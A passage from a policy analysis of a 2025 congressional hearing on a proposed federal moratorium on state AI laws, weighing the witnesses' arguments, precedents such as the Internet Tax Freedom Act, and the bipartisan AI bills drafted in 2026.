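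State laws could more easily slow the *use* of AI. Bhargava told Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, that the competition with China extended to health care, transportation and every other industry that AI improves. A hospital might well put off buying a tool if it couldn't tell which rules applied. This version of the argument is stronger, and comparing adoption in states with and without such laws could test it, but nobody at the hearing offered such a comparison.

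China also regulates AI. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, described China's 2023 rules, which exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. She asked whether American companies could count on the same certainty. Her example suggests that a country can regulate public AI services and still catch up with the United States, particularly if it does not regulate research.

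### What witnesses at other hearings wanted

State AI laws hardly came up at the subcommittee's February 12 hearing on manufacturing. Fry asked Barbara Humpton, the head of Siemens USA, whether fragmented rules made it harder for manufacturers to adopt AI. She said her team was "burning a lot of calories" tracking federal, state, local and foreign regulation. That is a real burden, but it extends well beyond state AI laws.

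Jason Oxman, who leads the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, said that Europe had fallen behind by putting regulation first. But when John James, a Michigan Republican, asked him about energy for data centers, he said the biggest obstacle by far was local, state and county permitting. The moratorium would not have affected ordinary permits for power plants. Oxman also wanted the government to revise the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration export control that limited how many advanced AI chips many countries could buy. He said that national security had to be balanced against American companies' need to sell abroad. The Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule.

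The other two witnesses wanted government help more than relief from regulation. Jeff Kinder of the software company Autodesk said that small manufacturers faced global competition and struggled to pay for new systems, and he asked for tax credits and access to capital. Elisabeth Reynolds, a professor of the practice at MIT and a former Biden adviser, said that China's nonmarket practices and investors demanding quick returns had both squeezed American manufacturers. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, she also warned that tariffs on allies would raise the price of parts, and that foreign competitors, including China, would step in if the federal government withdrew its clean-energy funding.

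Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, warned the full committee on April 9 that China was "very close behind us", and that if it reached superintelligence first, the balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025) also records his view that overregulation was Europe's main problem and that overlapping local, state and federal rules were slowing America down. But he specifically wanted Washington to preempt the rules holding up power lines, which he said took 18 years on average. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI data company Scale AI, did ask for a single federal AI standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules. He also wanted the government to open more of its data to AI developers and to export NIST's methods for measuring AI.

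The subcommittee's hearing on semiconductors touched on China only briefly. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Hearing on the Semiconductor Ecosystem and Supply Chain* reports that Evans said the Chinese were trying to "hoover up" information about American chips, and that an industry witness described the security controls protecting his company's manufacturing secrets.

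### Trust and the "race to the top"

Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, countered the majority at the May hearing by arguing that the threat to American leadership was inaction, because AI without guardrails would erode public trust. He had a bill to make companies disclose more about the safety of self-driving vehicles, and he expected disclosure to speed up adoption by giving people confidence in the best technology.

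Kak called for a "race to the top", in which American products would win because they were safer and worked as promised. She said dishonest sellers would deter private investment, and that states were helping the industry by going after the worst of them. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, had made a similar point on April 9, saying that losing the public's trust "isn't going to help our competition with China either".

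The argument is reasonable for products that can hurt people, since few people would ride in a driverless car they thought unsafe. It is weaker for the race to build the best model, which a lab can win without the public's trust. Mullin and Kak gave no figures showing that people adopt AI faster where the law protects them, so their case was no better tested than Thierer's.

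## Whether to block state laws before a federal standard exists

Hardly anyone at the May hearing disputed that Congress should write national rules for AI. Trahan, one of the moratorium's harshest critics, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, business and consumers. In his opening statement, Guthrie promised a national framework and rejected a "free-for-all". The parties split over whether to block state laws before passing national rules. Castor said that blocking the states first was "putting the cart before the horse", and Schrier urged Congress to "first pass essential national protections, and then deal with preemption."

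Blocking state laws first makes sense if existing law can protect people in the meantime and if the ban speeds up federal rules. Republicans argued that both were true.

### What would have protected people in the meantime

Obernolte said states could still enforce laws that didn't specifically target AI, and he told anyone who thought the ban would override consumer protection to "read the freaking bill". Thierer listed laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and consumer protection, and quoted Biden administration regulators and the Massachusetts attorney general, who had all said existing law applied to AI. Evans, a former police officer, pointed to about three pages of exceptions and asked whether the country could still keep children safe, and Thierer said it "absolutely" could.

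But Thierer misread the bill when he explained why. He said it "very clearly states" that the bill's primary purpose is to remove legal impediments to AI. In the bill, that phrase is a condition state laws must meet to avoid being blocked, and a law making chatbots safer for children would fail it. A general ban on deception would also fail it on a literal reading, although a court could have sided with Obernolte by deciding that such a ban doesn't "regulate" AI.

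Veasey described how New Orleans police secretly relied on privately run facial recognition cameras despite a 2022 city ordinance restricting the technology. Heather called this "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue", since a rule was already on the books. The example weakens Heather's argument because the moratorium, on its face, would have barred the city from enforcing that rule.

Kak's main reply was that some harms can't be repaired afterwards. "Prevention is the cure", she told Soto, and lawsuits are slow and expensive even when money can make up for the damage. Her examples show that general law does apply to AI, but remedies often come late. A system in Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, about seven years later. The Federal Trade Commission used its ordinary powers against Rite Aid, but only after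 the drugstore chain's facial recognition had misidentified shoppers. Kak also described a grandmother in Texas who got a call from a cloned voice asking for bail money. That is fraud under existing law and would have stayed illegal under the moratorium.

Three cases show more precisely what the ban would have left in place.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to an AI character on the chatbot service Character.AI. Kak and Castor described the chatbot's role in his death as established fact, but they were repeating allegations from his mother's lawsuit. She sued under laws that aren't specific to AI, including negligence, product liability and Florida's ban on deceptive trade practices. On the day of the hearing, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

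The moratorium probably wouldn't have stopped Setzer's mother from suing, because it restricted enforcement by states and localities, not suits by parents. The company might have argued that a court enforces state law when it awards damages, but that argument is weak. The moratorium would, however, have stopped state officials from enforcing the civil duties in New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Obernolte was therefore probably right about the lawsuit, and Kak was right that it came too late for Setzer.

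Utah requires businesses to tell customers who ask whether they are dealing with generative AI, and imposes civil fines for violations. Because the requirement applies only to AI, a block on state AI laws would have stopped Utah from enforcing it. The state's general consumer law would still have covered a company that falsely claimed its chatbot was human, but without a specific duty to disclose, a company that said nothing would have been harder to punish.

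Minnesota makes it a crime to spread certain deceptive deepfakes of a candidate shortly before an election, and lets the attorney general ask a court to stop them. The House-passed moratorium had an exception for criminal penalties, so prosecutions could have continued. It's less clear whether the attorney general could still have sought a court order. States could not have enforced laws that targeted AI and carried only civil penalties.

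### What state officials told Congress

Forty state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on May 16 to oppose the ban. According to Castor's summary of the letter in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, they said states had acted because Congress had not. They cited laws on AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters and consumers, algorithms that set rents, and spam calls and texts.

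The attorneys general have an interest in keeping their powers. But they also enforce the general laws that Obernolte and Thierer were relying on, and they evidently didn't think those laws were enough. Pallone also raised the problem of enforcement, asking in his statement who would enforce even a new federal AI law when the Trump administration was firing technical experts and weakening independent commissions.

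The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents lawmakers of both parties, sent its own letter opposing the ban on May 13, the day the markup began. The Center for AI and Digital Policy drew on the conference's research in its submission to the House Energy and Commerce Committee for the hearing. The center said state bills clustered around consumer protection, deepfakes and government use of AI, and proposed national minimum standards that states could build on. Minimum standards would preserve the state protections, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

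### Whether a ban would have hurried Congress

Obernolte said nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years. He wanted it to last "months, not years", and thought the ten-year term would signal to everyone that they needed to negotiate. Trahan, by contrast, called the moratorium "another disincentive for us to act urgently".

Trahan's prediction is more convincing. A company that dislikes state AI laws has a reason to support a federal law that replaces them. Once a ban has suspended those laws, the company already has most of what it wanted and loses little if negotiations fail. Consumer groups would be more eager for a deal but would have less to offer in return. The bill also set no deadline for Congress to write national rules, and the ban would have continued if Congress did nothing. A one-year ban would have fitted Obernolte's argument much better.

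He cited data privacy as evidence, saying states had passed privacy laws first, felt "creative ownership" of them, and were now the chief opponents of a federal standard that would override them. Trahan and Pallone blamed House Republican leaders, who they said had given in to Big Tech. Bilirakis answered that Democratic leaders had blocked a privacy bill too.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers were talking about different bills. In July 2022 the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, didn't bring it to the floor and said it fell short of California's protections. California's governor and privacy agency also opposed it. These events support Bilirakis's account, and Obernolte's at least as far as California is concerned.

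The second bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, collapsed in June 2024, when the committee's Republican leaders canceled a markup just before it was due to start. House Republican leaders had objected to the bill, as Trahan and Pallone said. Big Tech opposed it too, and civil rights groups had turned against it after its drafters removed protections against discrimination.

Even Obernolte's best example doesn't show that Congress must block state laws before it sets a federal standard. Pelosi objected that the federal bill would replace stronger protections with weaker ones. Congress could have met that objection by strengthening the bill or letting California keep its law. Blocking state laws before they become established would avoid the objection without improving the bill.

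Many states already had laws on nonconsensual sexual images, but that did not stop Congress from passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed two days before the hearing. The act requires platforms to remove such images, including deepfakes, within two days of a victim's request. The House approved it 409 to 2. It was an easier case than privacy, though, because it covered one narrow harm and left state laws in place.

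### The precedents

Thierer's main precedent for a moratorium was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which he said had protected interstate commerce from multiple and discriminatory taxes. He argued for a moratorium again before a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025.

The 1998 law was much narrower than the AI moratorium. It barred new state and local taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce, but it did not affect consumer protection or other state laws. States that already taxed internet access could continue. The ban was to last three years while a commission studied the issue.

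Congress then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Thierer can fairly say that online business grew under it. But a temporary ban that became permanent is an awkward precedent for Obernolte, who wanted the AI moratorium to end within months. A tax ban is also easier to leave in place indefinitely than a moratorium on state AI laws, because nobody needs a federal internet tax to protect them from harm.

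Bhargava cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent, saying it replaced a patchwork of state internet laws with a national framework. But the Act set federal rules at the same time as it limited state power, so it is a better precedent for Schrier's position than for the moratorium. Soto pointed to Section 230, a rule from the same period that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He said that it made sense when the internet was new but that Congress had been slow to revisit it.

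Pallone cited the House AI Task Force report of December 2024, which Republicans had also praised. According to his statement, its chapter on preemption identified both benefits and drawbacks, recommended a study, and advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it overrode state laws. The moratorium came before any such study, and its definitions were broad.

This was awkward for Obernolte, who had chaired the task force. His answer was that the large number of state bills in early 2025 had made the matter urgent. That urgency might justify acting before a study was finished, but it doesn't explain the broad definitions.

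### What the national rules would contain

The witnesses who favored a national framework didn't want the same one.

| Witness | Main proposal | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Bhargava | Short disclosures about training data, training methods, testing and possible harms | Yes |
| Thierer | Risk standards developed through NIST, alongside existing law | The standards would be voluntary |
| Kak | Bans on the worst practices, impact assessments, disclosure and data minimization | Yes |

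Bhargava based his proposal on what General Catalyst already asks of companies before it invests. The firm checks how they collect data and train their models, tests what the models produce, and has founders write down what could go wrong. He wanted startups to help design the federal version, and he wanted an agency with enough expertise to respond to what companies submitted. He also suggested sandboxes, which let companies test products under government supervision, and thought health care would be a good place to start.

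Thierer wanted to build on NIST's existing standards, which companies and other groups had helped to write. When Harshbarger asked what a voluntary federal trust label should include, Thierer recommended "bottom-up, flexible" rules without naming any elements. Such standards can help careful companies, but others can ignore them.

Kak wanted bright-line rules that would take certain products off the market without a long argument over each case. She also wanted data minimization, which limits companies to the personal data they need for a particular purpose, as well as impact assessments and disclosure by model developers.

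In a case like Setzer's, Bhargava's plan would require the developer of a companion chatbot to write down the risk that a lonely teenager might become dependent on it. Kak's would let the government forbid designs that exploit that dependence. Thierer would let the company follow voluntary standards, with general law applying if it caused harm.

Bhargava and Kak still agreed that disclosure about data and testing should be mandatory, which could have been the start of a bipartisan bill.

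### What the two sides drafted in 2026

A year after the hearing, Obernolte and Trahan produced a draft together. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join. The two reached a deal without a moratorium to prompt negotiations, though her explanation suggests that advances in AI mattered more than pressure from state laws.

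Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on June 4, 2026, combined federal requirements with preemption of state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have brought penalties of up to $1 million a day.

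This was much closer to what Democrats had asked for in 2025. Utah's disclosure duty and Minnesota's election deepfake law would probably have survived, because both concern how people use AI. A chatbot safety law might have been harder to classify if it required a developer to change the underlying model.

The draft would still have displaced some important state laws. According to a document from Trahan's office, these included California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt the three frontier laws. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

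Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn existing state protections into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a sensible test, and the 2025 moratorium would have failed it.

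On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on one part of the draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would impose duties that vary with a developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and the model cards that Bhargava had wanted. Like the draft, it aims to set uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state laws.

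Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Trahan's revised version would keep stronger state laws in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that two rival proposals would do the same: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

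The revision removes the risk that Congress will replace strong state rules with weak federal ones, but it gives up the single national standard. A company could have to follow a new federal law and every stricter state law. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must preempt state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would preempt state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

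Without waiting for Congress, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

None of these bills had become law by December 4, 2026. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and the new Congress. Democrats take control in January, when any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again.
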